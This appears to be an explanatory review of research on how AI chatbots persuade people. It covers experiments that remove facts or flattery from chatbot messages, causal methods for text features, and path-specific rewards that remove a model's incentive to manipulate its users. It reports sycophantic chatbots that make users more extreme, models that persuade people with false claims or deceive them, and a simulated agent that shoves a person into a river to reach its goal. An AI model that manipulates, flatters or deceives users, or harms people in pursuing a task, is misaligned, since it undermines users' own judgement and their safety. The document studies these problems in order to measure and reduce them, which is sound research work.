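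Besides facts, the prompt forbade "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and any other strategy that relied on reasons. It also left out the full version's instruction to address concerns and counterarguments. In the transcripts, the restricted chatbots used less evidence, and they also did less to encourage reflection and to answer likely objections in advance. The experiments therefore support the claim that facts and reasoned argument together produced more than half of the effect. They can't show how much of that share came from facts, such as a statistic about housing, and how much came from good arguments that contain no statistics.

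The results are also weak evidence about how facts persuade people. People might accept the facts, or they might think a chatbot that cites facts is competent. The Canadian data allow a limited check on the second explanation. Among people who heard the case for Carney, those whose chatbot used no facts ended with 0.6 points less trust in AI than the others, with an interval from 3.0 points less to 1.8 more. A large loss of trust is therefore unlikely in that group. But the question was about AI in general, and people could find one chatbot vague without changing their opinion of AI.

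Banning facts removes both true and false claims. Lin and colleagues had a language model with web access rate the accuracy of the messages from 0 to 100. In Canada, the average was 80.7 for the full version and 75.9 for the version without facts. In Poland, the averages were 78.5 and 77.6, a difference well within chance. The messages were thus no more accurate after the ban, although ratings of vague praise for a candidate are hard to interpret. The reductions of 5.9 and 7.7 points combine the effects of accurate claims and of false or slanted ones, so they can't be assigned to the information path or to the path through misleading claims.

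Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* introduced the research by saying that AIs are equally persuasive when they tell the truth and when they lie. The bans on facts can't show this, but an experiment by the same team with 2,306 Americans comes closer. Messages in favour of Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy than those in favour of Kamala Harris. Yet the pro-Trump chatbot raised the share of people intending to vote for Trump by 1.4 percentage points, and the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share for Harris by 2.1, with overlapping intervals. But the two chatbots also defended different candidates, so other differences between them could hide the effect of accuracy.

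To isolate the effect of false claims, researchers have to ban only false claims. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* examines whether simple design choices can make a model less able to mislead people without making it worse at debunking. As described earlier, models instructed to be accurate persuaded fewer people of conspiracy theories. Suppose a stove experiment had three arguing chatbots: an unrestricted one that raised belief by 10 points, one limited to accurate claims that raised it by 8, and one that made no claims and raised it by 4. False claims would then have added 2 points beyond the effect of the accurate claims that replaced them. The 4-point difference between the accurate chatbot and the one that made no claims would still mix the effects of fair information and misleading selections of true facts.

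The other two Polish versions are relevant to flattery and emotion. In the version that wasn't personalised, the chatbot received a generic request instead of the participant's own reasons and was told not to adapt its content or tone. It used less empathic listening, rapport building and storytelling than the full version. The effect fell by only 1.6 points, when it should have collapsed if feeling listened to had been essential. But the experiment doesn't show that personal attention is unimportant, because the interval allows a loss of 6 points, more than half the effect, and the chatbot still acknowledged each message politely.

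The version without advice on how to persuade is an example of a weak removal. The researchers deleted the passages that recommended facts, analogies and a respectful tone, but the chatbots used much the same strategies as before, apart from telling fewer stories. The small change in persuasion is therefore weak evidence about the effect of any of those strategies.

One of Lin and colleagues' conclusions needs more caution. When the pro-Nawrocki chatbot used no facts, Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent, and the researchers conclude that the chatbot caused this. It may have, since a poor argument can make a candidate look weak. But people chosen for a high first score tend to score lower the second time, and without a neutral group we can't tell how much of the shift was due to this. The researchers themselves use this explanation for a fall in voting likelihood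 among people who had started at 100 per cent.

### Debunking without counterevidence

In an experiment with 1,297 people, Costello and colleagues compared eight versions of a conversation in which GPT-4 tried to debunk conspiracy theories. The debunking effect disappeared only in the version where the model tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

Some of the other arms removed different components. Belief still fell when the AI gave people factual information without otherwise trying to persuade them, when it was concise, when participants knew that it aimed to change their minds, and when they had been asked to debate it. The effect therefore doesn't require a hidden purpose, long messages or an explicit attempt to persuade.

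Only the arm without evidence failed. If evidence worked only when the model was trying to persuade, the arm without persuasion should have failed too. Evidence therefore appears to be necessary and largely sufficient for the effect, at least within a conversation about the participant's own theory. However, a model that only informs people still chooses which facts to give them, so its messages may contain a good deal of implicit argument.

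A small effect of rapport or rhetoric could easily go undetected in this study, so a null result doesn't show that the effect is zero. If the 1,297 people were evenly divided, each arm had about 160. With a standard deviation of 20 points in belief change, the average for one arm would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

The experiment supports the claim that these conversations work because of counterevidence. It doesn't show that people were persuaded by accepting particular facts, or that all the facts were true. Costello and colleagues also report that reasoning-based tactics were the only significant mediator among the model's strategies, and that people who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the model's rational, evidence-focused approach. Both findings fit the experiment's result but are weaker evidence, because the analysis of strategies faces the usual confounding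 between mediator and outcome, and people may prefer to think that reasons changed their minds.

People may also give up a conspiracy theory because they regard an AI as neutral or unusually knowledgeable. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested this with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or some other poorly supported belief. The conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought the AI was a human. Changing who people think they are talking to isolates one component better than banning facts does, because the model can follow the same instructions in both cases. Users may still write different things, though, and the model's replies would then differ too.

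Removing evidence eliminated the effect on conspiracy beliefs but only reduced the effect on Canadians' choice of candidate. The subject may explain the difference. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so a chatbot that offers no evidence gives a believer little reason to abandon it. A preference between politicians also depends on values and impressions, which a chatbot can appeal to without citing anything. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differed in their samples and in how they banned the chatbot from using evidence. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that facts will account for the same share of the effect in another subject.

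### Validation and one-sided facts

A sycophantic chatbot combines at least two components, approval of the user and facts that favour her side. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje and colleagues, compared such chatbots with disagreeable ones that challenged people's views, in three experiments covering 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable ones made them less so.

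PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that the third experiment led to the conclusion that one-sided facts drove the changes in attitude and validation drove the enjoyment. A clean test of that conclusion would compare a chatbot that presents one-sided facts without validating the user with one that validates the user without presenting facts. Researchers would not need to control how flattered people feel.

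Such a test could show that two components affect different outcomes, which is more convincing than a single null result. If validation affected neither attitudes nor enjoyment, the chatbot's praise might have been too weak for people to notice. An effect on enjoyment but not attitudes would show that people noticed the praise, and would make it less likely that feeling flattered has a large effect on political attitudes. However, praise strong enough to please people may still be too weak to persuade them.

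The split between ingredients does not separate the flattery path from the information path, because one ingredient may act through both. A chatbot that lists only facts in favour of a user's opinion is also agreeing with her, which may make her feel that it thinks well of her judgement. Some of the effect of one-sided facts may therefore pass through flattery. Some of the rest passes through the path of misleading claims, as in the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used.

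People's judgements of bias also complicate the comparison. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased, so the same one-sided facts could be more persuasive when they come from a chatbot that agrees with the user. Removing validation might make the user examine the facts more suspiciously, even if the facts stay the same.

The result may also be specific to politics, where a chatbot can find plenty of facts for either side. The chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* had few facts to select from beyond what people told it about their personal conflicts, so approval itself, or a one-sided interpretation of the user's story, probably did more to convince people that they were right. An experiment that removed each of these in turn could show which one did.

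### Opinions and signatures

The experiments described so far measured what people said they believed or preferred. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also measured whether people acted. In the larger of two studies, 9,950 British adults talked to a current language model about a neutral subject or about a real petition, such as one against facial recognition. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. The researchers also measured how much participants' support for the petition changed.

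Each persuasive conversation used one of eight randomly assigned strategies. Some prompts asked the model to stir up moral outrage, help the person plan when and how to act, describe the regret they might feel if they did nothing, or give facts about the issue. One prompt described all the other strategies and let the model choose among them. All the prompts shared a set of instructions to persuade the person to sign.

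Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 19.7 percentage points on average. The prompt with facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at producing signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points. Planning raised it by 21.2 points and the combined prompt by 23.7. The correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the earlier study.

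Hackenburg and colleagues describe the effects on support and on signing as uncorrelated, but the data are compatible with quite strong relationships. Treating each condition as one data point, a rough 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from −0.6 to 0.8 for the eight strategies and from −0.5 to 0.5 for the 15 combinations. The different ranking of the information prompt on the two outcomes is better evidence that opinions and signatures respond to different things, and so is how much people said they had learned. Average reported learning in each condition correlated with the effect on support at 0.87 in one study and 0.85 in the other, but with the effect on signing at −0.15 and −0.16.

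Information may still help obtain signatures, since the information prompt raised signing by 16.2 points compared with a neutral conversation. The experiment added strategies rather than removing them, so the model could still cite facts when its prompt recommended planning or regret. The results suggest that emphasising facts gains fewer signatures than emphasising most other strategies. To learn whether facts are necessary, researchers would have to ban them, as Lin and colleagues did, and see whether fewer people signed.

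The study also asked participants how strongly they had experienced the mechanism behind each strategy. Each prompt generally scored highest on the mechanism it was meant to activate. Implicit mediation needs this kind of check, but the scores don't show that the mechanism produced the signatures. A prompt about regret could make people feel regret and also notice that the chatbot was trying hard to get them to sign.

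A component may also affect different people depending on which outcome is measured. The effects on support were mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and the effects on signing mainly among those who did. Suppose the stove chatbot's facts persuade doubters that stoves are dangerous, and its practical advice gets worried owners to replace theirs. An experiment that measured only belief would attribute nearly all of the chatbot's effect to the facts, and a developer might see no reason to examine the advice.

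### When the parts don't add up

The losses from removing each component in turn should not be treated as shares of the total effect. In the Polish experiment, the effect was 7.7, 1.6 and 1.8 points smaller in the three restricted versions than in the full one. These losses add up to 11.1 points, more than the full effect of 9.9. The estimates are too imprecise for the excess to mean much, but even perfect estimates could add up to more than the total, or to far less.

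The table gives two invented versions of the stove experiment, with changes in belief measured against the neutral chatbot.

| What the chatbot uses | Facts and compliments reinforce each other | Either is nearly enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Facts only | 5 | 9 |
| Compliments only | 3 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Loss from removing facts | 7 | 2 |
| Loss from removing compliments | 5 | 1 |
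| Loss from removing both | 9 | 9 |

When the ingredients reinforce each other, the separate losses add up to 12 points, although removing both costs only 9. When either is nearly enough, the separate losses add up to 3. A developer who tested one removal at a time would conclude that neither ingredient mattered much, and would be wrong about the two together. In general:

Loss from removing both = loss from removing facts + loss from removing compliments − interaction

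The interaction is the effect with both ingredients, minus the effect with each one alone, plus the effect with neither. It is 3 points in the first case and −6 in the second. Removing the ingredients one after the other gives shares that add up to the correct total, but the size of each share depends on the order of removal, as it did with natural effects.

For the same reason, a component can be necessary without producing the whole effect. Removing either the battery or the bulb from a torch eliminates all of its light. This could also explain the null effect of debunking without counterevidence. Tact might make people more willing to consider evidence, in which case it would contribute nothing when there was no evidence to consider.

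The effects of components can also overlap because an outcome has a ceiling. If either a moving story or a practical plan would persuade someone to sign a petition, removing one from a conversation that contains both doesn't change whether they sign. Models create further overlap when they replace what researchers forbid. A chatbot that can't use facts has more room for stories, so the loss from banning facts is the effect of the facts minus the effect of whatever replaces them.

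The petition study shows how hard it is to check whether the effects of separate strategies add up. The seven single strategies raised signing by an average of about 19 percentage points each. Their effects sum to about 134 points, but signing can't rise by more than 100. Each effect includes whatever a persuasive conversation achieves without any special strategy, so the sum counts that part seven times. Nobody knows how large that part is, because no arm received the common instructions alone.

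If such a conversation raised signing by 15 points, the seven strategies used separately would add a total of about 29 points, while the combined prompt would add 8.7. If it raised signing by a little over 18 points, the two totals would be equal, but the information prompt would then have reduced signing. The combined prompt also let the model use as many or as few of the strategies as it liked, so it didn't test all seven at full strength.

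Testing every combination of seven components would take 128 versions of the chatbot. A developer considering two changes needs only four: the current chatbot, one version with each change, and one with both.

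## Changing one feature of a message while holding the rest fixed

Instructions to a language model rarely change only one feature of its messages, so those four versions may not answer the developer's question. Told not to flatter, the stove chatbot stops writing "You ask sharp questions", and its messages get shorter. It may also sound less warm, refer less to what the user has said, and use the freed space for two more claims about smoke. An instruction to use no facts removes the figures, and probably also much of the length and the confident tone. In the election experiments, the ban on facts also removed reasoned argument.

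In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) trace the problem to the way models learn which words and ideas occur together in real texts. As a result, an instruction to change one idea can also affect the ideas that usually accompany it.

A randomised comparison of prompts measures the combined effect of everything the new instruction changes, which is what a developer needs to know before releasing the chatbot with it. To learn whether compliments persuade people, a researcher needs messages that differ in compliments but match in everything else that matters.

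### Features that nobody can assign directly

Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call such a feature a latent treatment, meaning one that an experimenter can change only by changing the text. Assigning texts to readers at random makes the groups of readers alike, but the texts can still differ in other ways. In one of their invented examples, researchers randomly assign people campaign advertisements to test whether negative ones reduce turnout. Some of the advertisements also discuss policy, which the researchers don't measure.

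| Advertisement | Share of all advertisements | Turnout among viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Not negative, no policy | 20% | 40% |
| Not negative, policy | 40% | 50% |
| Negative, no policy | 30% | 35% |
| Negative, policy | 10% | 39% |

Making an advertisement negative lowers turnout by 5 percentage points if it doesn't discuss policy and by 11 if it does. Half of all advertisements discuss policy, so the average effect is a drop of 8 points. Average turnout is 36 per cent after negative advertisements and 46.7 per cent after the others, a difference of 10.7 points. This simple comparison overstates the effect because discussing policy raises turnout, and only a quarter of the negative advertisements discuss it, compared with two-thirds of the others.

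Let Z be 1 if a text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let B stand for its other features. The effect Fong and Grimmer want is:

Average effect = Σ { E[Y(Z = 1, B = b)] − E[Y(Z = 0, B = b)] } × P(B = b)

The simple difference between readers of the two kinds of text equals this effect under four conditions:

- Each person's response depends only on the text she reads herself.
- Who reads which text is random, or as good as random.
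- Some set of other features, together with the measured one, accounts for how people respond on average, and every combination of those features occurs both with and without the measured one.
- Across the texts, the other features are either unrelated to the measured one or have no effect on the outcome.

A careful experimenter can secure the first two assumptions. The fourth is the regression assumption that no important variable is missing, applied to texts instead of people. When it fails, the measured feature stands in for an unmeasured one, which Fong and Grimmer call aliasing. They reviewed 51 articles that used texts as treatments, drawn from two leading political science journals. About two-thirds of the 29 survey experiments were open to aliasing, and nearly all used a single text for each condition.

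Testing only one pair of messages also limits what researchers can conclude, even if the pair is perfectly matched, because compliments may work differently in a longer or more technical message.

Fong and Grimmer therefore recommend using many versions of each text. To study whether Americans' past commitments to Hong Kong increased support for its protesters, they combined passages on seven subjects into 555,660 possible texts, with 100 versions of the passage on commitments. That passage raised support by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale in 2019 and by 2.7 points when they repeated the experiment in 2020. Many of the texts mentioned dates from the 1980s and 1990s, which might themselves have affected readers. Because the dates varied between texts, Fong and Grimmer could code them after the experiment and adjust for them, which changed the estimates only to 4.7 and 2.5.

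Researchers can examine any feature of a text after an experiment ends, but they may be unable to measure the hidden traits that complicate ordinary mediation analysis, such as a person's tendency to worry. They can't adjust for the whole text, however, because identical texts can't differ in whether they contain compliments, which leaves nothing to compare. They also shouldn't adjust for consequences of the feature they are studying. Fong and Grimmer treat a harsh tone as part of what makes an advertisement negative, and some warmth is similarly part of a compliment.

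Their framework concerns messages, not states of mind. Everyone who reads the same text receives the same features, so researchers need sequential ignorability, or a substitute, only to draw conclusions about what readers feel.

### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Fong and Grimmer's approach requires someone to think of the features that might cause trouble. Imai and Nakamura try to adjust for them without naming them. Their method uses a language model's internal representation of a text, the numbers it computes while producing the words. It has six steps:

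1. Researchers have an open model write the messages from randomly assigned prompts, or repeat existing messages word for word.
2. Each message goes to a randomly chosen person, whose response the researchers record.
3. People or software code whether each message has the feature, such as a compliment.
4. The researchers extract the representation. For the version of Llama 3 that Imai and Nakamura used, they take the 4,096 numbers belonging to the last token, the final word or piece of a word.
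5. A neural network compresses these numbers into a summary, called a deconfounder, that helps predict responses to messages with and without the feature.
6. A second model uses the summary to estimate how likely each message is to have the feature, and the researchers combine the two sets of predictions.

The final estimate is the average over all messages of:

μ₁ − μ₀ + Z(Y − μ₁) / π − (1 − Z)(Y − μ₀) / (1 − π)

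Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the predicted responses with and without the feature, Y is the actual response, and π is the estimated probability that a message with that summary has the feature. The first two terms give the predicted effect. The others correct it using the prediction errors, with more weight on messages that have the feature when their summary made that unlikely, or lack it when their summary made it likely. Researchers fit the models on one part of the data and calculate the estimate on another, so that the estimate doesn't rely on responses the models have memorised.

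Step 5 needs care because the full representation determines the text, including any compliment, so adjusting for all of it would again leave nothing to compare. Imai and Nakamura train the summary to predict only responses, not the feature. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) cites an argument that such adjustment can still cause bias if the representation encodes the feature.

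The method's central assumption, separability, is that a writer could change the feature without changing anything else that affects the response. Changing "He is a doctor" to "She is a doctor" does not change the profession. But changing "Mrs." to "Mr." in "Mrs. Park loves her children" also requires changing "her" to "his", so researchers cannot separate the title's effect from the pronoun's. Researchers must also be able to code the feature from the text alone, and the model must always produce the same text from the same representation.

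Imai and Nakamura tested the method on real responses to biographies of American politicians. Voters had given the biographies 5,291 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, and 362 of these were for biographies that mentioned military experience. The method estimated that military experience raised ratings by 4.9 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Two older methods, which learn a representation of the text from the data, gave −4.3 and an implausible 45.7. The true effect is unknown, so the test shows only that the new method gave the most believable of the three estimates.

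Simulations with a known true effect are more informative. In 200 trials with moderate confounding and separable features, the new method was wrong by 1.1 points on average, compared with 8.0 for the simple difference between groups. When the feature and the confounder were overlapping topics, the new method was wrong by 6.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the simple difference, and its 95 per cent intervals almost never contained the true effect. A researcher who checked the estimated probabilities would have seen a warning sign, because many were close to zero.

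For the stove chatbot, the method seems to work better for compliments than for facts. A writer can usually delete a compliment without changing the argument, but adding six facts to a message will almost certainly make it longer and more specific.

Imai and Nakamura also offer a way to estimate the effect of noticing a compliment. Researchers ask people after the final rating whether they noticed one, and use the compliment's presence in the text as an instrument for noticing it. The estimate applies to compliers, the people who would notice a compliment if the message contained one and not otherwise. The method assumes that a compliment has no effect on anyone who fails to notice it, which Imai and Nakamura accept may be false.

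*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* mentions a 2026 extension by Nakamura and Imai to sequences of text features. Researchers who applied it to chatbots would still have to account for how each user's replies affect the next message.

### Prompts, rewritten messages and edited replies

Experimenters can also try to prevent the differences instead of adjusting for them. They have three practical options:

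| Method | What the experimenter randomises | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Factorial prompts | Several instructions, independently of each other | Anything the model changes in response to an instruction |
| Rewriting a fixed message | Which version of the message a person reads | Side effects of the rewriting |
| Editing live replies | Whether an editor alters the model's draft before the user sees it | Side effects of the editing, and everything that follows the user's next message |

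With factorial prompts, the experimenter might randomly tell the stove chatbot to give compliments or not, to make many claims or few, and to write 60 words or 120. That makes eight prompts, and every conversation provides evidence about all three instructions. For texts with several features, *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) uses the average marginal component effect, the effect of changing one component averaged over the settings of the others. Here it would be the effect of an instruction. The instructions are assigned independently, but the features they produce may still be related. For example, a chatbot told to give compliments in 60 words may have to drop a claim to make room.

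Rewriting offers more control. A model or a person writes a message, an editor adds or removes compliments, and each participant reads one version at random. The facts, their order and most of the wording can stay the same. Researchers should use several original messages so that the result doesn't depend on one of them.

During a live conversation, a second model could remove compliments from each draft reply before it reaches a random half of the users. The first edited reply differs from its draft only through the editing, but users may then answer differently, and the conversations diverge. An experimenter who edits every reply therefore estimates the effect of a policy of removing compliments, including its effect on what users say. To isolate the effect of compliments in one reply, the experimenter could randomly decide at each turn whether to edit the reply, then ask the user for a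 rating straight after it. The model writing the drafts should receive a conversation history containing the edited replies, because otherwise it may refer back to praise the user never saw.

### An experiment on detail and confidence

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used the second method in a preregistered experiment, reported in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. They showed 304 Americans AI answers about factual claims and matters of opinion. Each participant rated 24 statements from 0 to 100, before and after reading an answer about each one. The answers came in six styles, which combined two levels of detail with three levels of confidence.

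Wu and colleagues first had a model write a short answer in a neutral tone, with one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic. They then gave the model this answer and extra facts, and had it write a detailed version with at least two of each. Finally, they had the model rewrite both versions with hedges such as "I'm not sure", or with assertive phrases such as "undoubtedly", while keeping the content the same.

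| Comparison | Extra movement towards the AI's position | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed against short | 3.7 points | 1.2 |
| Neutral against hedged | 5.8 points | 1.2 |
| Assertive against hedged | 3.4 points | 1.2 |

Detailed answers and neutral ones also made people more likely to switch sides, but assertive answers did not reliably do so more often than hedged ones. Wu and colleagues found no significant interaction between detail and confidence. Because their statistical model includes that interaction, the figure for detail strictly applies to hedged answers, and the figures for confidence apply to short answers.

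The measured effect of "detail" is the combined effect of citations, facts and statistics. Detailed answers were presumably longer too, and the article reports neither their length nor a check that the rewriting changed only what it was meant to change. The experiment therefore supports the claim that fuller answers persuade more, but doesn't show whether extra facts would persuade anyone without extra citations.

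The confidence results come closer to isolating one feature. Hedged and assertive answers both added phrases to the same text, so length and the rewriting itself probably explain little of the 3.4-point difference between them. The neutral answers had nothing added, so their lead of about 2.4 points over the assertive ones could come from a more believable tone, smoother prose, or both. That lead is only about twice its likely standard error, so it is weak evidence that overconfidence backfires.

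Wu and colleagues adjusted for whether participants thought the AI agreed with them, which they measured after the answer. That can cause bias, but participants misread the AI's position about equally often in all six styles, so the bias is probably small. They misread it in almost 10 per cent of trials, which shows that readers don't always perceive a feature that researchers code from the text.

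### Checking the pairs

Before using rewritten pairs, researchers could run several checks:

- **Other features.** Coders who don't know the purpose of the study rate both versions for compliments, confidence, warmth and clarity, and software counts words and claims. The researchers decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept. A difference that is merely not significant may just mean that they checked too few pairs.
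- **Claims.** Someone lists the claims in each version and compares them one by one, since two messages can make the same number of different claims.
- **Naturalness.** *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) includes a scale for altered texts, on which the top score goes to text that reads like normal human writing. Both versions should score equally well.
- **A blind guess.** After hiding the compliments, the researchers train a classifier to guess which version each message came from. If it succeeds on new messages, the versions differ in some other way. Failure is reassuring but proves little with few messages.
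- **Sham rewriting.** An editor rephrases some messages without touching the compliments. If this changes beliefs, rewriting has an effect of its own. Using rewritten text in both groups reduces the problem.

Imai and Nakamura suggest a further check of their method: altering only the feature, collecting responses to the altered texts and comparing the new estimated effect with the original. This costs more because it needs new participants, but it tests the assumption directly.

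Small differences between versions need not ruin a study. Suppose the versions with compliments contain half a claim more on average, and beliefs move 3 points further after them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more belief change. At that rate, the extra half claim would explain 0.15 of the 3 points. Even at ten times that rate, it would explain only half of the effect.

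Length is harder to hold fixed, because deleting a compliment shortens the message and replacing it with neutral words adds something new. Researchers can test both versions. If the versions have similar effects, length probably matters little. If they don't, researchers should report both results instead of choosing one as the effect of flattery.

### What a fixed message leaves out

Researchers get this control by fixing the messages in advance, so participants can't have a conversation with the AI. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their participants couldn't ask questions, which limits how well the results apply to ordinary use of AI. If a stove owner says that hers has a new filter, a fixed message can't respond to her, though a response may be what would persuade her. The limitation may be greater for studying flattery, since praise such as "That's a sharp question" makes sense only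 if she has asked a question.

A feature may have a smaller or larger effect in fixed messages than in conversation. Researchers could use rewritten pairs to find out which features change beliefs on their own, then edit live replies to test the most important ones. They should not drop a feature just because it has no effect in the rewritten pairs, because some kinds of persuasion may work only as a response to what the user has said.

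## Can the estimates validate a path-specific objective?

Knowing which features of a message change beliefs does not stop a model from learning to use the wrong ones. A developer can have an editor delete compliments from the stove chatbot's replies, but if training rewards every change in belief, it still favors any other tactic that the editor misses. A path-specific objective changes the reward. The theory behind it is about incentives, but the experiments described so far measure effects on people. Such an experiment can confirm that the objective worked only if incentives and effects are closely connected.

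### A reward that ignores flattery

Farquhar and colleagues use Z for the delicate state. Besides political beliefs, their examples include a market price, because the law may forbid paying a trading agent to move it. The designer chooses a default action, ā, and pays the agent for each action a as follows:

Path-specific reward = U(a, Z(ā))

U is the ordinary reward, and Z(ā) is the value the delicate state would have had under the default action. In the earlier flattery example, U is the change in belief, Z is whether the person feels flattered, and the default is the neutral chatbot, which makes 20 per cent of people feel flattered. The arguing chatbot changes belief by 6 points in people who don't feel flattered and by 12 in people who do.

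Now suppose training produces a second version with weaker arguments, worth 5 and 11 points, that makes 90 per cent of people feel flattered.

| Chatbot | People who feel flattered | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| More flattering, weaker arguments | 90% | 10.4 | 6.2 |

Ordinary training would select the second version, while path-specific training would keep the first. Subtracting the neutral chatbot's 0.4 points from the original's 7.2 gives 6.8, the natural direct effect with the neutral chatbot as the reference. The 0.4 is the same whatever the agent does, so leaving it out doesn't change which version scores higher.

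Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define the incentive that this reward removes. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over Z if, for every optimal policy, its expected reward would change if Z alone responded as though the agent had acted differently:

E[ U(a, Z(d)) ] ≠ E[ U(a, Z(a)) ]

Here a is the optimal action and d is some other action. If the original arguing chatbot were optimal under the ordinary reward, replacing its flattery with the neutral chatbot's would cut its reward from 10.2 to 7.2. The difference of 3.0 is a natural indirect effect, and Everitt and colleagues point out this correspondence.

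They also prove that a causal graph allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through Z to the reward. The path-specific reward uses a graph without the arrows from the agent's actions to Z, so there is no such chain and no control incentive. In the real world those arrows are still there, so the chatbot can still flatter people, but it gets no reward for doing so.

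Farquhar and colleagues tested such an agent in a small simulation where the goal was to reach an ice cream before it melted. A long path earned 1 point, and a short path earned 10 but had a person standing on it. An ordinary agent shoved the person into a river and took the short path. The path-specific agent, whose reward was calculated as if the person were still standing there, took the long path. But when the researchers made this agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path.

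Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it is less reassuring in a conversation. A user may arrive already frightened, or the chatbot's first message may frighten her by accident. The objective removes the reward for creating fear, but if the default for the next turn starts from her current fear, the chatbot can still get more reward by choosing arguments that work well on frightened people.

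### Unknown defaults and unmeasured feelings

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond one time step, experiments can't identify the path-specific effect. The obstacle is the recanting witness described earlier, which in a conversation could be the user's first reply. In a simulation, the designer can still calculate the effect by running the same user through both conversations.

Where that isn't possible, they suggest that the designer forecast how the delicate state would develop under a trusted default policy, assume a simple rule for how it usually changes, or hold it at its current value. These estimates may be wrong, but each removes the incentive as long as the assumed value doesn't depend on what the agent does. If the designer wrongly believed that the neutral chatbot flatters 30 per cent of people, the original arguing chatbot would earn 7.8 points instead of 7.2, but it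 still couldn't earn more by flattering more people.

Designers can therefore remove an incentive without knowing how large the forbidden effect is, but anyone verifying the result has to estimate that effect.

Errors in measuring the delicate state are more serious than errors in the default. With the noisy anxiety questionnaire described earlier, half of anxiety's effect appeared as direct in the regression. A developer who used that regression to calculate the reward would still reward the AI for that half, and therefore for alarming sentences. Farquhar and colleagues list the difficulty of observing psychological states among the obstacles to using their method.

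### Protecting too much of the mind

A cautious designer might want to protect the user's whole belief, which can work for a recommendation system. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding such a system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system then gains nothing by changing those opinions, but it can still be rewarded for finding posts the user already wants.

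The stove chatbot has no such alternative, because its job is to change what people believe. If the whole belief were treated as the delicate state, every message would be scored on the belief the person would have reached after a chat about travel. An accurate figure for smoke particles would score the same as an invented one, and the chatbot would have no incentive to explain anything.

A similar problem arises when researchers train a model to resist pressure on its own answers. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) built a test in which a user disagrees with the model and the prompt states how reliable the user is. The model should treat the disagreement as evidence if the user is reliable, and only as pressure if not. A model trained only to resist pressure did so even when the pressure was worded in unfamiliar ways, but it updated on real evidence only about 1 per cent of the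 time.

The designer of the stove chatbot therefore has to protect something narrower, such as whether the user feels flattered or accepts false claims. To protect users from false claims, someone has to decide which claims are false, a difficulty that using a delicate state was supposed to avoid. The training will also treat a fact-checker's mistakes as the truth.

Where the facts are known, a developer can reward accurate beliefs directly. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how far a listener's beliefs ended up from the truth, for instance about the features of a house for sale. The listener was played by another language model. They then trained a model with a reward based on deception, and report 77.6 per cent less deception than in other instruction-tuned models. A reward of this kind depends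 only on the listener's final belief, so flattering a buyer into an accurate belief would score as well as explaining the facts to her.

### Less incentive and less effect

Suppose a developer trains two stove chatbots from the same starting model, one with the ordinary reward and one with a path-specific reward that protects people from flattery. An experiment finds that flattery carries 3 points of the first chatbot's effect and half a point of the second's. To conclude that the new objective worked, and will go on working, the developer needs three premises:

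1. A model without the incentive causes less change through the forbidden path.
2. Researchers can measure that change.
3. What they learned about the forbidden path in one model still holds for a newly trained one.

The theorem about incentives doesn't establish the first of these. A path-specific reward doesn't penalise flattery, so if the starting model already flatters people, training may not remove the habit unless the compliments take up space that the chatbot could use for arguments. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) contrasts path-specific objectives with impact measures, which penalise change in the protected state and so lead an agent to try to avoid changing people. An agent with a path-specific objective merely doesn't try to change them.

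This is why Farquhar and colleagues require stability, meaning that influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives being dropped or used as a hammer.

Their own simulation of a recommendation system was not stable, because its users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Path-specific training reduced the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully harming the accuracy of the recommendations, but it did not eliminate the drift. Even recommending articles at random caused some drift.

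Accurate recommendations sped up the drift, because they showed people the same topics more often. The stove chatbot could have the same problem, since its clearest explanation of what smoke does to a child's lungs may also be its most frightening. Training for clear explanations would then increase fear without rewarding it. Farquhar and colleagues call such cases incentivised side effects and leave them to future work. They also say stability seems hard to prove, although a single counterexample can disprove it.

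*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a broader "impact incentive", which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence helps the agent earn reward or is only a side effect. An experiment on users is closer to this broader concept because it detects both kinds of influence but can't tell them apart.

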